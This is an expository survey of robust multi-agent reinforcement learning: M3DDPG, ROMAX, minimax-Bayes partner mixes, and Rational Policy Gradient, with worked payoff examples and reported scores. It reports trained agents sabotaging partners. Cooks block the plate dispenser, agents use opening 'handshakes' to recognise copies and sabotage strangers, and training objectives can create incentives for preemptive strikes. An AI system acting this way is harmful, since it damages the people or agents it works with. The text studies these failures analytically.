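In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose observations an attacker can distort. They also reported scores without distortion, each averaged over 2,000 test episodes, and in those scores the gap almost disappears.

| Game | MADDPG | M3DDPG |
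|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −388.59 ± 60.72 | −390.94 ± 59.83 |
| Exchange target | −45.79 ± 23.50 | −39.55 ± 20.53 |
| Keep-away | −8.80 ± 5.07 | −8.54 ± 5.04 |
| Physical deception | 3.03 ± 0.67 | 2.12 ± 1.04 |

In cooperative navigation, M3DDPG and MADDPG differ by 0.6% of the score, far less than the spread. In exchange target, the other fully cooperative game, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner knows, so they have to learn to communicate. M3DDPG's average was better than MADDPG's here, although an agent that expected hostile messages should do badly. The perturbations were probably too small to make the agents ignore each other. M3DDPG fell short most clearly in physical deception, a game with an adversary.

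### M3DDPG in recent comparisons

Researchers still use M3DDPG as a baseline, with mixed results. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, trained three predators to chase one prey. Without any attack on the agents, M3DDPG scored 136.30 and MADDPG 134.59, each with a standard deviation of about 70. M3DDPG may still lower return when there is no attack, because Guo and colleagues kept only defended models that scored about as well as the undefended ones or better. They also changed the algorithm so that all agents shared one critic, and they multiplied the gradient by just 0.001.

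M3DDPG did far worse in Kim, Byeon and colleagues' *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their main test was SMAX, a benchmark based on battles between teams of units in the video game StarCraft. They trained each team against a range of opponent strategies and starting distances, then tested it on those configurations and on new ones. M3DDPG won 12.6% of battles in familiar configurations and 2.7% in new ones. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm with no worst-case objective, won 61.0% and 34.5%.

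Those figures compare two families of algorithms, and part of the gap may come from MADDPG itself. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes shortcomings of the original MADDPG in cooperative games with more than three agents, and notes that MAPPO does considerably better in the particle world. Li and colleagues also designed M3DDPG for continuous actions, while SMAX units choose from a list of actions.

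Kim and colleagues also built M3PPO, which allows a fairer comparison because it applies the same worst-case idea to PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to several agents. M3PPO won 40.1% of battles in familiar configurations, about a third fewer than MAPPO, and 15.3% in new ones, less than half as many as MAPPO. Worst-case training reduced clean return and didn't make the teams more robust to new opponents. A new opponent's strategy may be very different from a slightly perturbed version of an old one, so training against small perturbations may not prepare a team for it. The teammates had again trained together, so these results don't show how well M3PPO agents cooperate with strangers either.

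Games with mixed motives would be more informative about hostility, because an agent in them can gain at its partner's expense. Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms, including M3DDPG, on twenty such environments in *Coopetition-Gym v1*. They found that training with deterministic policies, the kind M3DDPG uses, sometimes broke down numerically, so a low return may reflect failed training rather than caution. The package also contains 101 partners with fixed levels of cooperation, so an experimenter could pair a trained M3DDPG agent with the most cooperative of them and check whether the agent cooperates in return. But each agent's action in these environments is a single number, so it could be hard to tell an attack from a refusal to cooperate.

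### The objection from ROMAX

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a single gradient step explores only the "locally worst situation", and that their agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. Sun, Kim and How (2021) objected in *ROMAX* that the value M3DDPG finds after one step is never lower than the true minimum over the allowed actions, and may be much higher. Training can therefore raise the value at the shifted action while the value at the worst action stays the same or falls.

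ROMAX instead computes a lower bound on the minimum. The critic is a network of units that each output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. ROMAX replaces the bend in each unit's response with a region bounded by straight lines. Minimizing this simplified critic is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the result is never above the original critic's minimum. Training raises this lower bound, which guarantees that the original critic's minimum is at least as high. The guarantee applies only to the critic's estimates, which can be wrong about the game. Because the bound can be far too low, especially early in training, ROMAX mixes it with the ordinary value.

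Sun and colleagues trained each method five times and matched each team against opposing teams from different methods and runs. They then added up each method's rewards from playing both sides.

| Combined reward | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −2.187 | −1.533 | −0.053 |
| Physical deception | −1.463 | −1.552 | −0.805 |

M3DDPG beat MADDPG in the first game but fell slightly behind it in the second. Sun and colleagues suspect that a step size tuned for one game doesn't suit another. They also repeated the disruptive-adversary test in predator-prey, freezing the prey and training new predators against it. M3DDPG and MADDPG did about equally well, whereas Li and colleagues had found M3DDPG clearly better.

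ROMAX searches its allowed set more thoroughly than M3DDPG does, but the set is still only a small ball around the partner's current action. The largest radius Sun and colleagues list is 0.1, so the set excludes attacks that require a much larger change of action.

### What a small α means for a first strike

For small steps of fixed length, M3DDPG lowers the value of the next state by about

$$\alpha\,\lVert\nabla_b Q\rVert.$$

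This works like a penalty on the agent at every step where its partner's action matters, and the penalty grows with the partner's influence. The agent can reduce the penalty by working where the partner has little influence. Disabling the partner also reduces it, so M3DDPG creates an incentive for preemptive hostility.

The incentive to disable the partner is usually small for the values of α in use. Suppose the gradient always has size 1, γ is 0.9 and the game never ends. The discounted penalties then add up to 9α, which is 0.9 for α = 0.1 and 0.009 for α = 0.001. The agent gains by disabling the partner only if it loses less reward than this total by doing so, including the reward it would have gained from the partner's help. The incentive grows with the damage a small change in the partner's action could do. If the gradient has size 100, the total for α = 0.001 rises to 0.9.

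In the salvage-robot game, the single step can miss the partner's most harmful action. Suppose the partner's cutter has a throttle *u* between 0 and 1, and damage rises linearly with it, so that a robot that holds gets 4 − 14*u*. A partner that means no harm keeps the throttle at zero. With α = 0.1, the fixed-length step raises the imagined throttle to 0.1. Holding is still worth 2.6, compared with −1 for striking, so the robot holds. It would strike only if α exceeded 5/14, the threshold from the original game.

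If the cutter does nothing below half throttle and disables the robot above it, the slope at zero throttle is zero, so the original form of the step doesn't move the partner's action, whatever α is. The robot holds because the algorithm has failed to find the threat. The third version of the step can also miss the threat. If the throttle is the partner's only control, its action has size zero when the cutter is off, so the perturbation is zero too, even if the damage rises evenly with throttle.

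The agents' experience also limits the threat. M3DDPG perturbs the partner's action only when updating the networks. In the game itself, the agents take unperturbed actions plus some exploration noise. If no partner uses its cutter during training, the critic has no data on what the cutter does and must extrapolate. It may then miss a real danger, or predict a false one that could lead the robot to attack a harmless partner.

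For these reasons, a lack of attacks in experiments with M3DDPG would be weak evidence about agents trained against a stronger adversary. The particle-world games are also a poor place to look for attacks, because agents can push and block each other but cannot permanently remove a teammate from play.

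## Worst-case mixes of partners: defection in the prisoner's dilemma, better teamwork in the kitchen

M3DDPG trains agents against hypothetical small changes to a partner's actions. Villin and colleagues instead collect a fixed set of complete partner policies and train the agent against the most damaging mix of them. They use this method for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without any earlier coordination. In a short prisoner's dilemma, the agent mostly defected, even against partners that cooperated. But in a cooking game, it worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained for the average partner did.

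### A game over which partners turn up

Designers who train against a pool of partners usually draw them with equal probability. The agent then learns to do well on average with that mix, but nothing guarantees its return if the real mix is different. Villin and colleagues let nature, the imaginary adversary of robust reinforcement learning, choose the mix instead. If β(σ) is the share of games played with partner σ, the maximin-utility version of their method solves

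$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,J(\pi,\sigma).$$

The idea comes from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), where nature picks a mix of environments rather than partners. In both papers, nature chooses without seeing the agent's policy. If it could see the policy, it would pick the single worst partner. When the set of partners is finite, the agent's guaranteed return is the same whichever side moves first, so there is a well-defined worst mix and a policy that earns at least as much on every other mix as on that one. The set also includes a copy of the agent, because agents may meet copies of themselves once deployed.

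The minimax-regret version replaces each return with the regret R(π,σ):

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\beta}\;\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,R(\pi,\sigma).$$

Both versions use gradient descent-ascent, in which nature and the agent take turns making small improvements. Suppose the agent scores 9 with a helpful partner and 3 with a difficult one, and meets each in half of its games. With a step size of 0.05, nature subtracts 0.45 from the helpful partner's share and 0.15 from the difficult one's, leaving 0.05 and 0.35. It then adds 0.3 to each so that the shares sum to one, which gives 0.35 and 0.65. The agent then adjusts its policy to raise its average return on the new mix. If the agent's scores didn't change, the helpful partner's share would fall to zero at the fourth step.

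In the regret version, nature raises the shares of the partners with the largest regret. The most anyone could earn with a partner doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent's update is the same in both versions, and they differ only in which partners the agent practices with. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the procedure converges for certain simple policies when only one agent is learning. The proof doesn't cover games between the agent and its copies, so Villin and colleagues approximate the single-learner case by using older versions of the policy as the copies.

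Unlike the regret version, the utility version can get stuck on a partner with whom every policy scores equally badly, such as a cook who blocks the only doorway for the whole game. To rule this out, Villin and colleagues assume that the set of partners is "non-degenerative", meaning that for each partner at least two policies earn different returns.

This condition is weak. A partner that always defects in a prisoner's dilemma satisfies it, because the agent earns more by defecting back than by cooperating. The agent can learn something from such a partner, but not how to treat one that cooperates.

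### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Villin and colleagues used these payoffs for each player:

| Agent's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The players meet for three rounds and remember the earlier moves. The game is small enough to compute every gradient exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results.

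There were nine training partners. One always cooperates, one always defects and one moves at random. Two play tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move, and two are contrarians that do the opposite of it. One of each pair opens by cooperating and the other by defecting. Of the last two partners, one cooperates until the agent defects and the other defects until the agent cooperates. For the test, Villin and colleagues sampled 512 new partners, each with a probability of cooperating that stays within 0.25 of the corresponding training partner's at every point in the game.

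| Training | Average, training partners | Worst case | Worst regret | Average, test partners | Worst case | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| None (random moves) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

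With the training partners, each of the first three methods scored best on the measure it was designed for. Compared with training on the uniform mix, maximin training raised the worst case from 2 points to 3 but lowered the average return by 0.85 points, or 10%. Its average was only slightly better than that of random moves. The worst regret, 9.00, comes from games between the agent and its own copy, in which both defect in every round and earn 3 points each instead of the 12 each they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

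The maximin agent averaged a higher score with the test partners than the agent trained on the uniform mix did. Villin and colleagues conclude that a best response to a population isn't necessarily the most robust policy for new partners. But the higher score doesn't mean that the maximin agent cooperated better. The test partners are noisier than the originals, so their moves depend less on how the agent has treated them. Cooperating with them therefore brings less in return, while defecting still gains one point in every round. If the test partners' probabilities differ from the originals' by an average of one eighth, an agent that always defects would score about 8.3, close to the maximin agent's 8.34.

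Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training set. If each new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the worst-case return falls by less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2\,\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty,$$

where *T* is the number of rounds and ‖ρ‖∞ is the largest payoff in a round. Here that is 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points, more than the 3 points that the agent had guaranteed. The theorem therefore promises nothing in this experiment, although the measured worst case stayed at 3.00.

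How much return an agent loses through worst-case training depends heavily on which partners are in the training set. An earlier workshop paper, *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used the same game with only four training partners: the pure cooperator, the pure defector, tit-for-tat and the player that cooperates until the agent defects. Three of the four reward cooperation or at least allow it. With these four partners, the maximin agent averaged 6.82, about a third less than the 10.0 averaged by the agent trained on the uniform mix. With 32 randomly generated test partners, the order reversed again, and the maximin agent averaged 8.65 while the other agent averaged 7.74.

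### What happens after the partner cooperates

The maximin policy defects in the first round and keeps defecting as long as its partner does. If the partner cooperates, the policy cooperates or defects with equal probability. Villin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent hasn't learned how to respond to a cooperative partner, and they attribute it to the narrowing of the training mix.

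No policy can score more than 3 points against the pure defector, so nature assigns it more of the games. Once it is the only partner left, the agent never sees a partner cooperate. The gradient for the agent's choices after a partner cooperates is then zero, and the probabilities of those choices stop changing.

The effect appears in a match with the tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating. The payoffs below follow from the action probabilities that Villin and colleagues published, which they rounded to one decimal place.

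| Round | Tit-for-tat | Maximin agent | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects, copying round 1 | Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Copies the agent's move in round 2 | Either, with equal probability | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 8 | 5.5 |

The agent trained on the uniform mix cooperates twice and then defects in the last round. It earns 13 points with this partner, which earns 8. The minimax-regret agent earns about 11. It cooperates 70% of the time in the first round, and if both sides cooperated in that round, it cooperates again 80% of the time. So the minimax-regret agent still responds to cooperation in this game, even though it also plans for the worst mix.

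The maximin agent could have recovered after its opening defection. If it had cooperated in the second round, tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the third, and the agent could have finished with 10 points. Its worst-case guarantee allowed this, because an agent that defects on a cooperating partner has already earned 5 points, more than the guaranteed 3, and no later move can break the guarantee.

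Villin and colleagues point out that a policy with the same worst-case return could therefore do better overall. They add that its worst-case regret could also fall, but this can't happen if the possible partners include a copy of the agent. To be sure of 3 points against the pure defector, the agent must defect until its partner cooperates. Two copies following this rule never cooperate, so the regret of 9 remains.

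*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure in agents that learn to navigate mazes. Some of the mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal on different sides, so no policy can do well in all of them. An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing these mazes, and the agent stops improving on ordinary ones it could have solved. Many policies have the same worst-case regret, and which one training produces usually depends on chance and the starting weights.

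One remedy is to run the game in stages. After the first stage, the algorithm freezes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in the mazes the adversary chose. It then repeats the game on the remaining mazes, and the agent may change only what it does in other situations. A designer could do the same with partners by freezing the agent's response to the pure defector and then training it with the other partners. This would keep the 3-point guarantee and give the agent experience of cooperative moves, although it might learn to exploit them.

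The maze results show that the regret version can also narrow in this way. It did better in the prisoner's dilemma because always defecting with a copy of itself gives the agent a regret of 9, so nature could raise regret by keeping a partner with whom cooperation earns more reward.

### Better scores in the kitchen

The second experiment used Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which two cooks make tomato soup and each receives 20 points per delivery. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues used two layouts, Circuit and Cramped, and neural networks with memory of earlier observations.

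Villin and colleagues trained ten partners for practice and another ten for testing, in small groups that could develop their own habits. They trained each partner on its own reward plus the other cook's reward times a weight, and varied the weight between −0.2 and 1.2 to make the partners differ. During this training, only the cook who delivered a soup received the 20 points. They then used each method to train an agent with the ten practice partners for 40 million steps, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

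They also tested the agents in the cooking scenarios of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent games with ready-made partners. Its cooking partners include skilled cooks, less skilled ones and some that don't move.

| Training | Practice partners: average | Worst case | New partners: average | Worst case | Melting Pot: average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
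| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Uniform mix | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Maximin training gave the best average score and the best worst-case score with all three groups of partners. In Melting Pot, its average was equivalent to nearly 14 soups, compared with fewer than 9 for the uniform mix. Worst-case training therefore does not always make agents worse teammates. Unlike the M3DDPG experiments, these experiments also tested agents with partners they had never met.

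The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only three seeds. The average score with practice partners had a standard error of 4.3 points for maximin training and 23.9 for the uniform mix. Every run used the same twenty partners, so these errors don't include the variation that would come from drawing different populations. The worst-case guarantee also transferred poorly to the second population, where the maximin agent's lowest score fell from 225.3 to 66.0.

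The maximin agent's largest shortfall with a practice partner was 266 points, or about 13 soups, compared with a policy trained for that partner alone. The minimax-regret agent's largest shortfall was smaller, at 230.7 points. With the Melting Pot partners, though, the maximin agent's largest shortfall was 118.0 points, against 187.1 for the minimax-regret agent.

Villin and colleagues also list three baselines from the original Melting Pot experiments, with averages between 78.6 and 102.3. These are poor comparisons because the baseline agents trained without the ten practice partners and received no extra reward for intermediate steps, whereas Villin and colleagues gave their own agents a point for each tomato placed in a pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* gives the lack of extra reward as the reason the baseline scores look so low.

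### Why the same method helped in one game and not the other

In the prisoner's dilemma, training with a bad partner teaches an agent to defect. In the kitchen, defecting would lower the agent's own reward as much as its partner's, because both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. Training with a bad partner there teaches the agent to fetch the tomatoes, watch the pot and deliver the soup by itself, and those skills remain useful with a good partner.

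The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can explain why the agent learns to defect, but not why it is unprepared for cooperation. Suppose each player instead received the sum of both players' payoffs. A round would then pay each of them 8 if both cooperated, 5 if only one did and 2 if neither did. Against the pure defector, cooperating for three rounds would earn the agent 15 points, while defecting would earn it 6. Even if worst-case training used only that partner, the agent would learn to open by cooperating. But it would still get no practice with partners that cooperate, so it might go on choosing at random after a partner cooperated.

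The practice partners in the kitchen were also milder than the pure defector. Villin and colleagues experimented to find a range of partner rewards that produced varied but cooperative behavior. About one partner in seven could be expected to put a small negative weight on the other cook's reward, but even that partner gained far more from delivering soup than from spoiling the other cook's. The worst partner available was therefore more likely to be clumsy or awkward than hostile.

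*ROTATE* (2025) builds a similar restriction into its objective by minimizing worst-case regret only with competent teammates. In both cases, the agent's good behavior depends partly on which partners the designer left out. If the set included a cook that stole dishes or blocked the pot, a worst-case agent might learn to guard the counters from everyone, though Villin and colleagues didn't test that.

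A third difference is that the kitchen agents kept playing with every partner throughout training. Nature had to draw a partner at random 5% of the time, so that training could keep track of the agent's score with each. With eleven possible partners, including a copy of the agent itself, each appeared in at least 0.45% of games, or roughly 180,000 of the 40 million steps. That may be too little to learn a partner's habits from scratch, but it prevents the complete loss of exposure seen in the prisoner's dilemma. It also allows nature to detect when the agent starts to do badly with a partner that nature rarely picks.

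The same rule wouldn't have produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If nature had kept 5% of the games for a random draw from the nine partners and the agent's copy, and given the rest to the pure defector, the agent would still open by defecting, because the pure defector would dominate its training. A partner that cooperated in the first round could be the pure cooperator, the contrarian or tit-for-tat, among others. Over the last two rounds, defecting earns 10 points from the pure cooperator, 10 from the contrarian, and 2 each from tit-for-tat and the player that cooperates until the agent defects. Cooperating once and then defecting earns 9, 5, 5 and 1 respectively. Defecting also earns more from the random player, so with more exposure to these partners, the agent would learn to exploit them by defecting throughout instead of making random choices.

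None of this explains why maximin training beat training on the uniform mix on the average score across the practice partners. Training on the uniform mix optimizes that average, so a fully trained agent could not have scored lower. The agent trained on the uniform mix must have stopped short of its best policy. On the Circuit layout, its learning curves show a score close to zero with at least one partner throughout training.

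Villin and colleagues suggest that nature's changing mix works like a curriculum. As the mix shifts toward partners with whom the agent is failing, the agent explores behavior it would otherwise never try. On this account, worst-case training did better in the kitchen because the agent learned faster, and pessimism about partners may have contributed little. An experimenter could check this by training on the uniform mix for much longer, or by switching to it after the agent had learned from nature's mix. If the gap closed, the advantage would be due to the order of training.

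The regret version may have done worse for a similarly practical reason. Villin and colleagues estimated the most an agent could earn with each partner by training a separate policy for that partner, and they suspect these estimates were too rough. If an estimate is too low, the agent appears to have little left to gain with that partner, so nature gives the partner little weight in the mix.

### Why the defections are hard to interpret

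An agent that defects in the first round harms a partner that has done nothing hostile, leaving it with 0 points instead of the 4 it would get from mutual cooperation. This isn't preemptive hostility, because the partner isn't disabled and can defect just as easily in the next round. Tit-for-tat does so because the agent defected first. In the salvage-robot game, by contrast, a strike removed the partner's ability to do damage.

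The payoffs also mix greed with fear, because defecting gains a point if the partner cooperates and saves a point if the partner defects. Since the two amounts are equal, an agent motivated only by greed would make the same choice in a single round as one motivated only by fear. The agent trained on the uniform mix has no worst-case objective, yet even it defects in the last round after its partner has cooperated twice. An experimenter would have to vary the gain and the loss separately to tell the motives apart.

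Lack of experience may also explain some of the defection, but it is unclear how much. With the nine training partners and a copy of itself, an agent that followed the published action probabilities would average about 7.1 points. An agent that always defected would average 7.6, closer to the reported 7.69. With the workshop paper's four partners, the published probabilities give an average of 6.8, almost exactly the 6.82 reported there. The agent in the larger experiment may therefore have defected against cooperative partners more consistently than the published probabilities imply.

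These possibilities call for different remedies. An agent that chooses at random after a friendly move needs practice with friendly partners. An agent that has learned to exploit them needs different payoffs or partners that retaliate. An agent that defects out of fear needs a smaller loss when its partner betrays it. The prisoner's dilemma scores can't show which remedy would work, and the kitchen scores don't help, because neither cook can gain there by letting the other down.

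## Self-sabotage, and the repair that requires a rational adversary

In the kitchen experiments of Villin and colleagues, even the most awkward practice partners gained more from delivering soup than from spoiling it. If a designer instead lets the adversary play any policy in a game with a shared reward, the adversary does the most damage by wrecking the task. This lowers its own reward as much as the agent's, but it is trained only to lower the agent's. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, which means acting against one's own reward in the game because the training objective rewards something else.

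### Why the agent learns nothing

Their example is a game with a single move. The agent chooses A or B, the adversary chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff. Payoffs like these produce the behavior they describe:

| Payoff to both | Adversary: C | Adversary: D | Adversary: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent: B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always chooses E, which gives the agent −1 whether it chooses A, B or any mixture of the two. Training adjusts a policy to raise its return, but here no adjustment does, so the policy stays as it was. An agent that was always choosing A will keep choosing A, and will get 0 with a friendly partner that chooses D. It scores low because training didn't change its policy, not because it became cautious or hostile.

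Minimizing regret helps in this game because every policy does equally badly against E, so none has any regret there. But regret doesn't always prevent sabotage. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues) gives an example in which a teammate chooses X or Y. With X, the agent gets 5 whatever it does. With Y, it gets 1 or 0 depending on its own choice. Only Y can cause regret, so a regret-maximizing teammate chooses Y, even though every possible agent would get more with X.

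In longer games, a teammate can behave well with its ideal partner and badly with everyone else. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where two players each choose H or T and both earn a point when they match. Either player can also choose S, which takes a point from each and ends the game. A teammate that always chooses H earns 5 with a partner that does the same and 0 with an agent that always chooses T, so that agent's regret is 5. If the teammate instead chooses S as soon as it sees a T, the agent's return falls to −1 and its regret rises to 6. The teammate still earns 5 with its ideal partner, because that partner never chooses T. When Wang and colleagues trained teammates to maximize regret, the teammates chose S with near certainty in over a third of the 341 situations that can arise.

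### Allowing only rational adversaries

To prevent sabotage, Lauffer and colleagues use the rationality requirement already familiar from the salvage-robot game. If *O* is the adversarial objective, such as the negative of the agent's return, the adversary solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\;O(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some policy}\ \pi',$$

where BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. The policy π′ need not be the one the agent actually plays.

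In the one-move game, this rules out E, because C and D both have higher payoffs than E whatever the agent does. If the agent always chooses A, the adversary now chooses D, which is the best response to an agent that chooses B. The agent gets 0 but can improve by choosing B more often. If it switches to B entirely, the adversary switches to C. In the only equilibrium, the agent chooses A and B half the time each, which guarantees it 0.5 against any rational partner.

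The agent is still somewhat conservative because the constraint removes sabotage from the uncertainty set, but the agent plans for the worst of the remaining partners. With a partner that always chooses C, the mixing agent gets 0.5, while an agent that always chose A would get 1. In a game with more moves, the mixing agent could watch its partner and adapt.

Requiring the adversary to be rational changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the most damaging adversary is already rational. It also doesn't rule out attacks when attacking can be a partner's best response, as in the salvage-robot game.

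### How Rational Policy Gradient works

A training objective can't easily require an adversary to play a best response to some partner. Rational Policy Gradient, the algorithm that Lauffer and colleagues built, therefore splits the adversary's role between two networks. The base agent plays with the victim, the agent under attack, but it trains in a separate copy of the game, where it tries only to maximize its own reward. Its partner in that copy, the manipulator, has the adversarial objective. The manipulator never plays with the victim, so it can hurt the victim only by choosing how to play in the copy, which affects what the base agent learns.

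Write θ for the base agent's parameters, φ for the manipulator's, *U* for the base agent's reward in the practice game and *J* for the victim's return against the base agent. One update is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\varphi),\qquad \varphi\leftarrow\varphi-\beta\,\nabla_\varphi J(\theta').$$

The first formula computes what the base agent would become after one more training step with this manipulator. The second formula updates the manipulator to lower the victim's return against that future base agent. Since θ′ depends on φ through a gradient, the algorithm has to differentiate through the base agent's learning step, a technique called opponent shaping. After updating the manipulator, the algorithm takes a real training step for the base agent. The victim needs no manipulator because it only maximizes its own return. The designer discards the manipulators after training.

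In the one-move game, suppose the base agent has already stopped choosing E and chooses C and D equally often, while the victim always chooses A. If the manipulator chooses A 30% of the time, C becomes less rewarding than D in the practice game. With α = 0.1, the look-ahead lowers the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.46, which also lowers the victim's return. If the manipulator chooses A only 10% of the time, the probability of C falls to 0.42. The manipulator therefore learns to choose B, which teaches the base agent to choose D. No manipulator could teach it to choose E, because the reward for E is −1 in the practice game too.

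The look-ahead can cover several steps. In this game, a long enough look-ahead let training settle on the equal mixture of A and B, which is normally unstable. This worked because the manipulator could anticipate that the victim would respond to any deviation.

The base agent trains with the manipulator but is then paired with the victim. If the two play very differently, the base agent may end up in situations it has never seen and act badly only because they are unfamiliar. The manipulator could even exploit this by making training as unlike the real game as possible. Lauffer and colleagues therefore use partner-play regularization, in which the base agent spends a small part of its training, usually 10% to 15%, maximizing its own reward with the partners it will face. If this share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence and the adversary is no longer adversarial.

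When Lauffer and colleagues used the method to train diverse policies, runs took about three times as long as with the unrepaired version. They also have no proof that the method converges to policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Scores in a coin game

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in STORM, a grid world where two agents pick up red and green coins. When the agents interact, the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection, and both earn a point if the colors match. In the version called unobserved STORM, neither agent can see where its partner is, which makes it hard to adapt to the partner.

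Each trained agent was then frozen and attacked by rational adversaries. One tried to minimize the agent's reward. Another tried to maximize the agent's regret by finding a partner with whom some other agent did well but the trained agent did not.

| Training method | Reward at end of training | Under regret attack | Under reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
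| Adversarial training, repaired | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Regret-based training | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Regret-based training, repaired | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Plain adversarial training failed completely because its adversary could guarantee a score of zero by collecting no coins, which left the agent with nothing to learn from. An unrestricted attack of the same kind reduced every agent's score to zero, regardless of how the agent was trained, so it could not be used to tell which agents were robust.

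Self-play has the opposite weakness. Its agent scored 0.98 with a copy of itself but only 0.16 with an unfamiliar, rational partner. Repaired adversarial training gave up some reward during training but held up much better under the regret attack.

The last column is less reliable. An attack that minimizes reward can choose from the same rational partners as one that maximizes regret, so it should do at least as much damage, yet it left the self-play agent with 0.96. Lauffer and colleagues found that it often missed weaknesses that the regret attack exposed, so the true worst case for the repaired agents may be lower than either figure. The 0.65 also comes from games against the adversary used in training, so it is not a clean return.

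A partner can produce a very low score without sabotaging anything. In the cramped-room layout of Overcooked, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational adversary. The self-play agent had learned to rely on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

### Cooks that block the plates

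The clearest case of agents harming their partners in these experiments comes from adversarial diversity, a method for producing varied practice partners. It trains several policies at once, each with a copy of itself, and rewards them for scoring badly with one another. For two policies, the objective is

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_1)+J(\pi_2,\pi_2)-\lambda\,\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2)+J(\pi_2,\pi_1)\big].$$

Adversarial diversity is based on the idea that two teams with different ways of working will do well separately and badly when mixed. CoMeDi, a later method, adds a safeguard meant to prevent sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents in the cramped room with both methods and with a repaired version of adversarial diversity that uses manipulators.

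| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity, repaired | 240 | 240 |

When Lauffer and colleagues watched the games, they saw cooks standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish. The cross-play scores of 2 and 1.25 are therefore not reliable evidence of diverse strategies. The repaired agents worked perfectly together, which suggests that this small kitchen offers few strategies that are both good and incompatible.

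The blocking harms a partner that has done nothing hostile, but these cooks did not learn it by preparing for hostile partners. In worst-case training, the agent maximizes its return while an imagined partner minimizes it. In adversarial diversity, the minus sign in front of λ is in the agent's own objective, so training rewards the agent directly for a partner's failure. If the cooks were retrained with a partner incapable of harm, they would still gain by blocking it, but that gain would disappear if λ were set to zero. The blocking is therefore neither preemptive hostility nor evidence that worst-case training produces it.

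An agent's behavior alone can't show whether it is sabotage. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow corridor that cooks well but, if its partner comes too close, stops for the rest of the game and blocks the kitchen. It may have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from one that rewards regret, because stopping hurts only partners that don't know to keep their distance. They therefore define sabotage as a property of the training objective instead of the policy.

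When Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with the repaired diversity method in ordinary STORM, where agents can see each other, the agents did respond to unfamiliar partners. Two agents from different teams started by collecting coins of different colors. After seeing the mismatch, they went back for a matching coin and earned part of the reward.

### Handshakes

A cook that blocks everyone would fail in self-play, so it has to distinguish copies of itself from strangers. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) explain that agents learn to do this through an opening signal, or "handshake." At the start of a game, a cook puts a plate in an odd place. If its partner picks up the plate, as a copy of the same policy would, the two make soup. If the partner keeps fetching onions, as a stranger would, the first cook sabotages the game.

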